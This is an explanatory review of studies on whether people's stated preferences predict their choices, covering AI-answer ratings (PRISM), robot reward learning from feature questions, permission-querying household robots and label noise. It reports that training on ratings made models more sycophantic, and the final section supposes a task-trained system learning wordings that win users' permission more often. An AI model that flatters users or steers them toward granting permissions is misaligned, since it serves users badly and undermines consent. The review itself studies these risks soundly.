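Participants' reasons for choosing an answer followed their opinion of it. Those who found an answer unusually creative tended to say they chose it for its creativity (a standardised association of 0.55). Their reasons had almost no association with how the chosen answer differed from the others in the matching text feature (0.03) or in length (0.05).

It is unclear how much self-knowledge this shows, because people gave the opinion and the reason together, in nearly the same words, after they had chosen. Someone who had forgotten why she preferred an answer could look at it again, decide that it was creative, and give that as her reason. The reasons people give also depend on the format of the question. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who had ranked two answers explained how the answers differed, while people who had rated them mostly explained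 what was good about each.

Halo effects could also link people's opinions of different qualities. In PRISM, across the 21 models, a model's average score on one of the seven qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92 with its average scores on the others. A halo effect would produce this, but so would some models being better than others at nearly everything. People's reasons were more specific than a pure halo effect would predict. The reason someone gave about creativity followed their opinion of the answer's creativity and had little to do with their opinion of its safety or writing.

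People saw longer answers as more "factual and informative", but this doesn't prove a halo effect. The survey combined the two adjectives in one question, and longer answers often are more informative.

Tom Hosking and colleagues provide better evidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), where they deliberately varied how assertive and complex the answers were. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness affected how they marked errors. Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as people judging assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Hosking and colleagues also found that people gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall preference scores.

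A rating for "factual" partly measures how confident an answer sounds. A company that collects separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and tone may think it has three independent measurements when one impression has affected them all. A user can also be right that she cares most about accuracy and still reward a confident mistake, because it seems accurate to her.

### Predicting which answer someone will prefer

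For someone designing an AI assistant, the practical test is whether knowing a user's priorities helps to predict which answers she will like. Chen and colleagues first built a general formula that used no personal information. Shown two answers that a person had rated differently, it picked the one she preferred 65.8% of the time. They then added various kinds of information about her:

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
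|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Reasons she gave in other conversations | −0.17 |
| Feature weights fitted to her other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, matched to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Requests and other comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better general formula | +1.11 |

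Extra information can make predictions worse because a program may learn patterns that arose by chance. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or one more correct prediction in about 770. That gain may also be due to chance, since the researchers tried a dozen additions and did not correct for the number they tried.

The results in the table are as discouraging about using people's past ratings as about asking them what they care about. A person's own past ratings did not improve predictions of which answer she would prefer, although they slightly improved predictions of the scores she would give.

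This happens even though people want different things. The researchers estimated that people's weights on length had an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 (on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary). If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. But six conversations per person are too few to tell who these people are. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations where people really did differ, the correlation was nearly as low. The reasons people gave were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves, but a person can give the same mistaken reason each time.

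### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement?

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and ratings, which may all be partly right.

People may not know what drives their ratings. To show this, researchers would need good measures of the qualities people named and reliable estimates of how much weight each person gave them. PRISM provides neither, so the weak link it shows between stated priorities and ratings is poor evidence that people lack self-insight. Morris and colleagues, who had both, found much more self-insight.

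The text features may also have measured the wrong things, and the stronger results for models' reputations support this explanation. However, two of the features did match what people perceived. Responses without cut-off text tended to seem well written, and responses with viewpoint phrases tended to seem to cover several viewpoints. Neither feature was clearly linked to people's priorities, but the estimates are imprecise, so this is only slight evidence against the explanation.

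Another possible explanation is that reputations did better only because they were more reliable, not because they were closer to what people meant. A model's reputation averages many people's opinions of many answers, which cancels out a lot of the noise that remains in a measure of a single answer.

Finally, people may want different things in different conversations. Length raised ratings more when the topic was controversial or the user's message was long, and refusals lowered ratings less on controversial topics. Similarly, a tenant's trade-off between rent and commuting can depend on whether she has room for a desk. The survey asked how important each quality was in general, so a person may have had no single answer.

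Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest varying qualities and concrete features independently, and asking people about the same things in both abstract and concrete terms before they rate any answers. Using answers from newer models would also help, because those in PRISM date from 2023 and 13% of those analysed stopped mid-sentence at a length limit.

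### The same people two years later

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the original participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026). By then, 32% used AI models every day, up from 5%. They showed each participant the description that person had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance, though the edits were usually small.

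The researchers then tested whether knowing these people's preferences made a model better for them. Each person talked to four versions of a small open model, Llama, without knowing which was which:

| Version | How often people preferred its first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings, with adjustments for this person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
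| Given a written description of this person | 17.7% |

Training on everyone's ratings brought most of the benefit. Adjusting for the individual raised people's ratings after a full conversation by about 1.5 points out of 100 and made no clear difference to which version they ranked first.

Giving the model a written description of a participant apparently made it less likely to be that person's favourite than giving it no description, but this is weak evidence against stated preferences. Half the participants got a version given only demographic facts, such as their age and employment. The rest got a version given a summary of their demographics, stated wishes and past ratings. Participants rated the version with the summary higher, at an average of 59 against 52 for demographics alone. Both kinds of description also made the model's answers shorter. Once the researchers allowed for length,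 the descriptions no longer significantly reduced the model's chance of being someone's favourite.

Ratings are also an imperfect standard here. Another AI model scored the conversations for sycophancy, meaning flattery and too much agreement. Among conversations of the same length, people rated the more sycophantic ones higher, and training on ratings made the models more sycophantic. In 2023, the same pool of people had described their ideal AI in terms such as factual and professional. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward flattery in a short conversation even though it serves them badly over months. If so, a user who says she wants honest criticism but rates flattery highly may have reported her interests accurately.

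People also gave somewhat inconsistent judgments within a single session. They rated and ranked the four conversations, but ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69% of the time. We can't expect stated priorities to predict ratings much better than people's own rankings do.

Participants found it more acceptable for an AI to learn from their ratings and stated preferences (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer what they wanted from sources such as their chat history or psychological profile (53).

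### Readers who describe their taste

Taste in fiction is a harder test, because people may struggle to say what makes a passage good. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to complete a survey about their reading and then choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. The survey asked which genres they enjoyed, why they read, and how important they found qualities such as rich characters and surprising plots.

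The researchers report that a program trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 76% accuracy. Programs that used survey answers and demographics, but none of that reader's choices, were between 50% (no better than guessing) and 63% accurate. The researchers conclude that stated preferences had limited use.

The gap is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers tested the 76% program after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best score on the ten test pairs. A program that guessed at random ten times and kept its best score would average about 74% instead of 50%. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so the 76% would be inflated by less than that, but it could still be inflated by a lot. A simpler program that was tested only once got about 62% from a reader's own choices, and a language model that turned those choices into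 a written profile got 61%. The best programs that used only the questionnaire did about as well as these two did with 90 choices.

None of this shows that the readers knew their own taste well. A program can often predict a reader's choice by picking the passage most readers would choose, and Chung and colleagues don't report how accurate a program would have been with no information about the individual reader. They suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few, or that some answers may have been misleading. The survey also asked about whole books, while the choices were between 150-word extracts, which have little room for a surprising plot.

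Readers' choices can still reveal differences that the readers were never asked about in a survey. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a program sorted readers into two groups using only the weights inferred from their judgments of stories. The groups roughly matched the readers' backgrounds, with most general readers in one group.

### Finding features that nobody listed

In all these studies, somebody chose in advance which features to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a computer to find them. The method first converts each pair of answers into numbers that represent how their meanings differ. A program called a sparse autoencoder then breaks these differences into 32 recurring patterns, of which about four apply to any pair. A language model looks at examples of each pattern and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally,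 a regression estimates how much each pattern changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) similarly compresses people's choices into a short list of readable principles, which can expose those people's biases.

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets and found that many preferences depended on the setting. Reddit users preferred informal answers, while PRISM's participants disliked them. PRISM's participants also disliked answers that asserted firm opinions, but they disliked it more when a model refused to express any opinion on a controversial subject, so a slider for "neutral" would not capture their preferences.

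The results also show that a weight inferred from people's choices can misrepresent their priorities. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that people rejected these answers because the models had brought up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of these people described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Asking them whether they cared about the environment would have given a better answer than studying their choices. An AI system trained on those choices might learn to avoid the subject even when a user needs to hear about it.

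Some participants in Community Alignment had written down why they preferred an answer, and the researchers used these explanations to check their method. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four patterns that distinguished the two answers. When the researchers substituted four patterns that did not apply to the pair, the figure fell to 33%. People's explanations therefore often describe real differences between the answers, but this doesn't show that those differences caused the choice. In the choice-blindness experiments, people given the wrong photograph could also describe the face accurately, even though they hadn't chosen it.

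People disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of her other choices by about 1%, and the program learned faster from conversations in which the answers clearly differed in format. Asking people directly about lists would take a few seconds, but the researchers did not test whether people's answers would improve predictions as much.

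## Robots and reward models that ask which feature mattered

Robotics researchers have tested whether asking people directly about features helps a machine learn their preferences faster. Basu and colleagues showed people two ways for a car to drive through the same traffic, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature most influenced their choice. The comparison can supply at most one bit of information, while naming one of seven features can supply up to 2.8 bits (log₂ 7) if people name the right one.

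### Turning an answer into weights

Basu and colleagues give this formula for the chance that a person names feature f:

P(f) = e^(β × w_f × d_f) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × w × d) over all the features)

Here w is a feature's weight, d is the size of the gap between the two options on that feature, and β is a noise parameter. If β is 0, the person names a feature at random. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to name the feature with the largest product of weight and gap. The formula works for features where more is better. If a feature has a negative weight, the formula predicts that the person is less likely to name it the more she dislikes it.

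The robot starts with several candidate sets of weights and a probability for each. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has two equally likely candidate weightings of two features, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and option A is better than option B by 1 on both features. A is then worth 1 more than B under either weighting. Both weightings predict the person's choice equally well, so the robot can't learn from that choice which weighting is right.

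Now suppose the person names feature 1, and β is 2.5. Someone with the first set of weights would name feature 1 with probability e² ÷ (e² + e^0.5) = 7.39 ÷ 9.04 = 0.82, and someone with the second set would name it with probability 0.18. The probability that the person has the first set of weights therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If β were 3.8, it would rise to 0.91.

If the person answers at random, the right value of β is 0 and the robot should learn nothing. A robot that assumes β is 2.5 will still move to 0.82, and asking again may make matters worse. Each time she names feature 1, the odds on the first candidate rise about 4.5-fold, and they fall by the same factor when she names feature 2. If she names feature 1 in 12 answers out of 20, the robot ends up more than 99% sure of the first candidate. Random answers would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

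Consistent mistakes are more harmful than random ones. If a passenger always names the distance to other cars because she thinks careful people care about it, each answer will make the robot more confident that distance matters to her, even if it doesn't.

Even a truthful answer can mislead the robot if the robot measures features differently from how people perceive them. Suppose a passenger says "speed" because one drive felt faster, although the two speeds were nearly the same. Because the difference is so small, the formula can fit her answer only by giving speed a very large weight. Chen and colleagues also had this mismatch between measured and perceived features with AI responses.

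### Ten students and a simulated car

Basu and colleagues described driving by seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In a pilot with a few people, they estimated β for feature answers at 3.8, but used a more cautious 2.5 in most simulations. The robot learned the simulated people's weights faster with feature questions than with comparisons alone.

They also varied how accurately the simulated people named features, while the robot kept assuming 2.5. As the feature answers approached chance, the robot's performance fell to about its level with comparisons alone. That is more reassuring than the coin-tossing example, but these simulated people got every comparison right, so their choices could correct the robot's mistakes, which the comparison in the two-feature example can't do.

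In the pilot, people also seemed to compare drives more accurately when a feature question came with the comparison. The noise parameter for comparisons was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. At those values, people would pick the better of two drives 99.6% and 83% of the time, respectively, if it was better by 1. People agreed that the feature questions had helped them compare. However, when the robot planned to ask about features, it also chose pairs of drives that differed on only a few of them, which are easier to compare. Either the questions or the easier pairs could therefore explain the difference in accuracy.

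Ten students took part in the main study. Each answered 20 comparisons without a feature question and 20 with an optional one. The researchers learned one set of weights from each group of 20, then showed the student how the car would drive under both sets in ten new situations. Students chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

This is good evidence that the method works, because the students judged the driving by their own preferences. It is weaker evidence that they knew how much each feature mattered to them. The robot received up to twice as many answers when it asked about features, and it may have asked for easier comparisons. The students could also have improved the car's driving by naming the features that most passengers care about. To test whether the students knew their own preferences, the researchers could have given the robot another student's feature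 answers and checked whether the driving got worse.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues also simulated people who skip a feature question when they are unsure. A simulated person skipped if she was about equally likely to name any of the seven features, with each probability between roughly 8% and 21%. The researchers tested this with one set of true weights and averaged the results over 100 runs of 40 questions. The robot's final probability for weights close to the true ones was 0.8 when the simulated people could skip questions, compared with 0.6 when they had to answer every one.

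The researchers then had the robot predict which questions people would skip and use those predictions to choose what to ask. They expected this to help, but the probability fell to 0.23, and the robot did about as badly as it would have without any feature questions.

The researchers suspected that the bad result came from the score the robot used to choose its questions, called volume removed. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) note in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that later research found this score can favour useless questions. The score is highest when every answer is equally likely. If the robot shows someone two identical drives, every candidate set of weights predicts a 50–50 choice, so the question gets the highest possible score even though her answer can't teach the robot anything. Newer systems choose the question whose answer should reduce the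 robot's uncertainty most. By that measure, a question about two identical drives scores zero. The bad result may therefore reflect a poor way of choosing questions rather than a problem with predicting people's doubts.

The simulated people also always knew when they were unsure. Real people often don't, at least when they report weights. Morris and colleagues found that how much insight people thought they had did not predict how accurate they were. An "I don't know" button helps only when people notice their doubts, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

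### What to infer when someone doesn't mention a feature

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) get more information from each comparison in two ways. They ask people to compare the options one feature at a time, for example by saying whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B. They also ask people to describe which features mattered, and infer that any feature a person leaves out did not matter in that comparison.

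That inference lets a computer invent extra comparisons. Take the tenant who gives rent a weight of 0.5, commute 0.3 and size 0.2. She chooses Flat B, which scores 58.5, over Flat A, which scores 53, and mentions only the rent. The computer swaps the flats' commutes and sizes and assumes that she would still choose the cheaper flat:

| Features swapped | Flat A's score | Flat B's score | Would she still choose B? |
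|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 38 | 73.5 | Yes |
| Size | 61 | 50.5 | No |
| Commute and size | 46 | 65.5 | Yes |

One of the three invented comparisons is wrong, although the tenant made the right choice and named the feature with the largest weight. Peng and colleagues' mushrooms have six features, so a person who names only one can generate 31 extra comparisons. Forgetting a feature can therefore produce many wrong comparisons, and people often forget features that matter to them. The researchers limit these errors by swapping only the values of the two options shown, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

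People also mention more features when they write more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of choices between AI responses, annotators had to explain each choice in one or two sentences, and their explanations averaged 215 characters. Explanations in an earlier dataset without this limit averaged 483 characters, and more of them mentioned each of the features the researchers searched for. The annotators who wrote less may have cared about just as many features.

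In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver corrects the steering of a partly automated car and says something like "Stay away from the cones!" A language model identifies which features she means, and the system changes mainly the weights on those, keeping the others close to their current values. This is safer than treating unmentioned features as irrelevant, because if the driver forgets to mention puddles, the car keeps whatever it had already learned about them. In driving and robot-arm simulators, this method reduced errors in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone. The researchers had set the true weights themselves, so this result shows that the system interprets remarks well, but it doesn't show that people's remarks are accurate.

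### People who were told what to want

Peng and colleagues also tested their method on 36 people, 12 for each type of question. They taught the participants to calculate how tasty a mushroom was with a formula. Each participant answered 30 questions as if the formula described their own taste. A computer learned the formula more accurately from feature comparisons and descriptions than from plain comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered.

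The study therefore tests whether people can communicate weights they have in front of them, which they could do perfectly without any insight into their own preferences. The same is true of the researchers' test on flight bookings, which used descriptions by people given random weights. One wrote "more stops good, but long length of stops bad", which few real travellers would say.

The study is more informative about effort. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms, and they took longer. People who also wrote descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer, although they had more to do. With only 12 people in each group, this result may be due to chance.

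In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) put feature questions to the designer of an AI system rather than its user. The designer adjusts the weights on a few features while the others stay fixed, and could watch the system's behaviour change as she does so. Fixing the other weights helps give the question a definite answer. The system treats her weights only as evidence about which behaviour she wants in the situation she was looking at. The researchers tested this on simulated designers, so we don't know how well real ones would answer.

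Newer robot studies have used real people but assigned them their preferences. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot had learned one of these goals badly. It asked for more demonstrations without explanation, asked for them after showing how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about.

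Of the three kinds of request, only naming the feature improved what the robot learned. But it also let the researchers treat the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. When they did this for all three, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the software having better information about what people were attending to, rather than from better demonstrations. People's movements also varied more on the features the robot had not named, probably because they paid less attention to them.

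In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers replaced the demonstrations with comparisons. The robot sometimes told the 12 participants which feature to focus on before asking them to compare movements. This made the questions easier and brought the learned weights closer to the ones the researchers had chosen.

In simulations, however, the benefit of focusing on a single feature peaked after a few questions and then declined. If someone judges movements only by their distance from a person, the robot learns that more distance is better, but not how much distance matters compared with keeping away from the laptop. As the answers accumulated, the robot gave distance more and more weight relative to everything else. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features herself. The researchers suggest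 that the robot should widen the question to include other features as it becomes more certain about the first.

Mirenzi and Admoni let the person choose the examples as well. In their simulations, a teacher who knew the true weights and exactly what the robot had learned so far needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions. This advantage depends on people knowing their own weights, which Mirenzi and Admoni assumed in the simulations.

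### Teaching a robot one's own preferences

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) had people teach a robot their own preferences. People compared two scenes at a time and chose the one in which the robot better respected a single feature, such as its distance from a person, or said that the scenes were equally good. One scene might show a blunt utensil close to someone and the other a sharp one further away. The robot learned from the answers how much a utensil's sharpness changes the distance the user wants.

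Twelve people answered 100 questions about distance from a person and 100 about distance from a stove. For each feature, they then rated how well four unlabelled versions of what the robot had learned, based on 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, matched their preferences. They rated every version based on their answers higher than the version based on none. The ratings improved little after 50 answers.

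The participants looked at what their answers implied and broadly endorsed it, so this is a test by reflection. But the comparison was easy to win, because the version based on no answers ignored sharpness and heat. A version based on what most people want might also have beaten it. Six of the 12 participants had similar preferences about distance from a person, and seven did about the stove. The others varied, so a typical person's preferences would not have suited everyone. The questions also covered one feature at a time, and participants never had to say how much of one feature they would trade for another.

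In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had annotators make 350 choices between routes for an off-road robot and tick reasons for each, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers trained a neural network to predict both the choices and the reasons, hoping that this would help it learn what people cared about.

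In simulated runs, a robot rewarded for both doing its task and following the annotators' preferences reached the goal without a collision 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a robot rewarded only for the task. But the second robot had learned nothing from the annotators, so the difference could come from their choices rather than their reasons. The higher success rate also doesn't show that the annotators knew why they had chosen a route, since almost anyone would want the robot to arrive without hitting anything.

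Language-model researchers have larger samples of people's own preferences. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read three of a user's earlier choices, along with anything the user had said about the answers they wanted. The model writes a description of the user's tastes, draws up a weighted list of criteria and scores new answers against it. In a preliminary experiment, the scores were more accurate when the model had users' stated criteria as well as their past choices than when it had past choices alone.

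This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that stated priorities barely improved predictions, even though both teams used PRISM. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' model can use wishes that people expressed in their own words, such as avoiding misinformation, as well as numerical ratings. It can also weight those wishes differently depending on the question. For example, the model gave some weight to creativity when one user asked for music recommendations, but gave weight to exploring several viewpoints instead when the same user asked about moral responsibility.

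The final version picked the answer that PRISM users preferred in about 65% of cases, or 68% when it combined several attempts with the preferences of similar users. Chen and colleagues' general formula reached 65.8% without any personal information. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs of answers with similar ratings, which are the hardest to predict. The improvement from stated criteria also doesn't prove self-knowledge by itself, because many people say they want accurate, helpful answers, and including those criteria could improve the scores for any user.

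Testing robots' feature questions on a larger group need not be expensive. For *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), researchers recruited 960 people online and paid them $1.80 each for a session of about seven and a half minutes. Half chose according to their own preferences and half played a role, but all answered only comparison queries. A similar study could add a feature question to each comparison, then train one system on each person's own feature answers and another on a stranger's. If people preferred the results of their own answers, that would show the answers conveyed something specific to them.

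## What errors in the answers mean for alignment methods that rely on asking

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the machine uses it, and machines rely on an answer most when it permits an action. A car that learns a slightly wrong weight on speed will drive a little faster than its passenger would like, but a household robot that wrongly concludes it may move a box can break whatever is inside.

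### Asking before changing anything

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues described a household robot that sorts the features of a home into three groups: free, locked and unknown. The robot knows that it may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked features, such as a priceless vase. All other features are unknown, and the robot treats each one as locked until the user says otherwise.

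In their main example, the user tells the robot to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as is safe. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. The robot could instead go through an open door, push aside either of two boxes, which may hold something fragile, and open a second door. Or it could walk around the boxes, which takes longer, and open the same door. There is also a third box and a third door.

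Asking about every box, door and carpet would be tedious for the user, so the robot works out which answers could affect its plans. It starts by assuming that it may change anything, and finds that its best route crosses the carpet. Then it assumes the carpet is locked, and finds that the best route moves the first box and opens the second door. It keeps locking different combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. The final list is the carpet, the first two boxes and the second door. No combination of answers would make it worth moving the third box or opening the third door, so the robot never asks about them.

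If the user will put up with only one interruption, the robot has to choose its question. Suppose it already has permission to open the second door, which gives it a safe route taking 20 seconds. Crossing the carpet would take 10 seconds, moving the first box 14, and moving the second box 15. For each question, the robot imagines the answers that would make it wish it had asked something else:

| Question about | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best other question | Regret |
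|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Carpet locked, first box free | 20 s | 14 s | 6 s |
| First box | First box locked, carpet free | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Second box | Second box locked, carpet free | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The robot asks about the carpet because that question has the smallest worst-case regret. Choosing this way is called minimax regret, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the user is to say yes.

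Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, extended the method to a robot that starts without a route it knows is safe. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for everything on some route or knows that every route involves something locked. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the job safely.

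This version does use the chance that the user says yes, and the order of the questions matters. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. The user has a 50% chance of allowing the change to feature 1, and a 60% chance of allowing each of the other two. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Starting with feature 2 or 3, which are more likely to get a yes, takes 2.24.

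### What the guarantee assumes

A robot built this way never changes a listed feature without permission. That protects the user only if the answers are correct, the list includes everything the user cares about, and permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others. The simulated users in both papers always answer correctly. The 2020 paper also takes the list of features as given and assumes the user understands it.

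Treating unknown features as locked doesn't protect a feature that isn't on the list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose designers gave it all the information it needs to push a box across a room quickly, but none about what pushing the box does to a rug. The robot will dirty the rug every time without asking, because it has no way to represent the question. Having users write the list wouldn't solve the problem, since people typically leave out about half of the features that matter to them.

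Permissions can also depend on each other, as with the two doors and the cat, and Zhang and colleagues sketch some ways to handle this. One is a third status for doors, "revertible", meaning the robot may open the door but must close it again before finishing. Where the rules are more complicated, the robot could treat a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes let it stay open, which is safe but wastes a little time. If the user has the same attitude to every box, the robot only needs to ask about one.

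These ideas help, but a robot that closes both doors before it finishes may still have had both open for a minute in the middle, which is long enough for a cat to get through. A fully general version would have to consider combinations of features, and ten features that can each be changed or left alone have 1,024 combinations. Zhang and colleagues accept that in the worst case the robot would have to plan for every relevant combination. They point out that shortcuts in choosing the questions can't make the robot unsafe, because it still acts only on permissions it has received, though this assumes the permissions are right.

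### How small errors add up

Suppose there are ten routes to the switch, each crossing a different carpet, and the user wants all ten carpets kept clean. The robot asks about them in turn. Each time there is a 5% chance that the user says yes by mistake, perhaps because he is thinking of a different carpet. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong permission is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

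| Locked features the robot asks about | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Each answer wrong 1% of the time | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

To keep the risk over ten questions down to 5%, the user could make a mistake only about once in 200 answers.

The robot in this example will use any wrong permission it gets, because it keeps asking until the user allows a carpet. In other homes, one wrong permission may do no harm. If the only route crossed two locked carpets, the user would have to wrongly allow both, and the chance of that is 0.25%. The mistakes may also not be independent. A user who thinks "dirty" means a little dust might wrongly allow all ten carpets. If mistakes always came together, the chance of making any would be 5% instead of 40%, but any user who made one would put every carpet at risk.

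The 5% figure is an assumption. People departed from their usual answer more than 5% of the time on the difficult kidney choices, and they missed faulty recommendations far more often than that, but both tasks were harder than answering a question about a carpet.

The proportion of permissions that are wrong also depends on how many features the robot is really free to change. If the user would let it change ten out of 100 features, a 5% error rate in both directions gives it 9.5 correct permissions and 4.5 wrong ones on average, so nearly a third of its permissions are wrong.

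A wrong refusal usually only delays the job. If the user mistakenly refuses the carpet in the first example, the robot turns off the switch up to ten seconds later. But refusals can also stop the robot from doing the job at all, and Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot which gives up in such cases is no use where some side effect is unavoidable. A user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a job that takes ten times as long. Their robot instead learns a penalty for each side effect, and the user limits how much worse it may do its main job to avoid them. This replaces a yes or no with something more like a weight, so a small mistake has a smaller effect. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. A refusal can also do harm if the job protects someone, as when the robot is bringing an inhaler.

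### Why errors in weights are usually more forgiving

Suppose an agent values flats using ten features, and the tenant's answer about each is off by about £20 a month in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about £63 (£20 × √10) rather than £200. This error matters only if it makes the agent choose a different flat.

Errors that all point the same way don't cancel out. If tenants overrate minor features, as participants in the early studies of self-insight seemed to, asking about additional minor features makes the total score less accurate. Searching also undoes some of the benefit of averaging, because an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 5,000 flats will tend to pick one whose score is too high.

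A system can often choose a good plan from very rough answers. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009), the user answers yes-or-no questions about whether something is worth at least a certain amount. The system keeps a range of possible values for each thing it asks about and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret over those ranges. It often finds a nearly optimal plan while the ranges are still wide.

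However, this is evidence only that the method tolerates vague answers, not that it tolerates wrong ones. Suppose a minute off the commute is worth £8 to the tenant, but she mistakenly says it is worth at least £10. The system discards every value below £10, including the true one, and no later answer can restore it. The maximum loss it calculates will then be too low, and nothing will indicate the mistake.

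Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much error a system can tolerate when it learns from comparisons between AI responses. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the records, then trained models to score responses. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved only when about 16% of the records were swapped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer checking only accuracy would probably not notice the errors.

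The damage depended heavily on which records were wrong. The models still learned most of what they should have when Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the widest gap between the two responses, but almost nothing when Wu reversed the 30% with the narrowest gap. This is worrying because people make most of their mistakes on close calls. The test exaggerates the danger, though, because Wu made every one of the closest calls wrong, whereas someone who can't tell two responses apart will pick the worse one about half the time.

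### When the questioner gains from a yes

If people form some preferences while answering, whoever asks can influence the answer. A robot that has to finish a job quickly does better when the user says yes. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks fixed questions, so it can't exploit this. But a system that chooses its own words and is trained to complete tasks might learn which wordings get permission more often, even if nobody intended it to. If a new wording raised the rate of wrong permissions from 5% to 10%, the risk of at least one wrong permission over ten carpets would rise from 40% to 65%.

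In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to make people's answers fit the assumptions used by learning algorithms. These algorithms have to assume something about how people compare two pieces of behaviour, and if the assumption is wrong, they learn the wrong thing. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving. One common assumption is that people prefer the stretch that earned more points. Another is that they prefer the one with better decisions, such as heading for the destination rather than picking up a nearby coin.

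Showing people the relevant number for each stretch, or teaching them to calculate it, clearly moved their answers towards whichever assumption the researchers had chosen. However, the lesson about good decisions didn't carry over to a different game. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. With nine people per question, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another wording significantly shifted answers towards an assumption the researchers weren't aiming for.

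The researchers say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That claim is reasonable in this experiment because they had given everyone the same points to care about, and in most of the tests the machine then recovered those points better. A more specific question can make an answer more accurate, as swing weighting does. But a tenant has no official list of points, so if the same techniques changed what she wanted, neither she nor the researchers would have anything to check her answer against.

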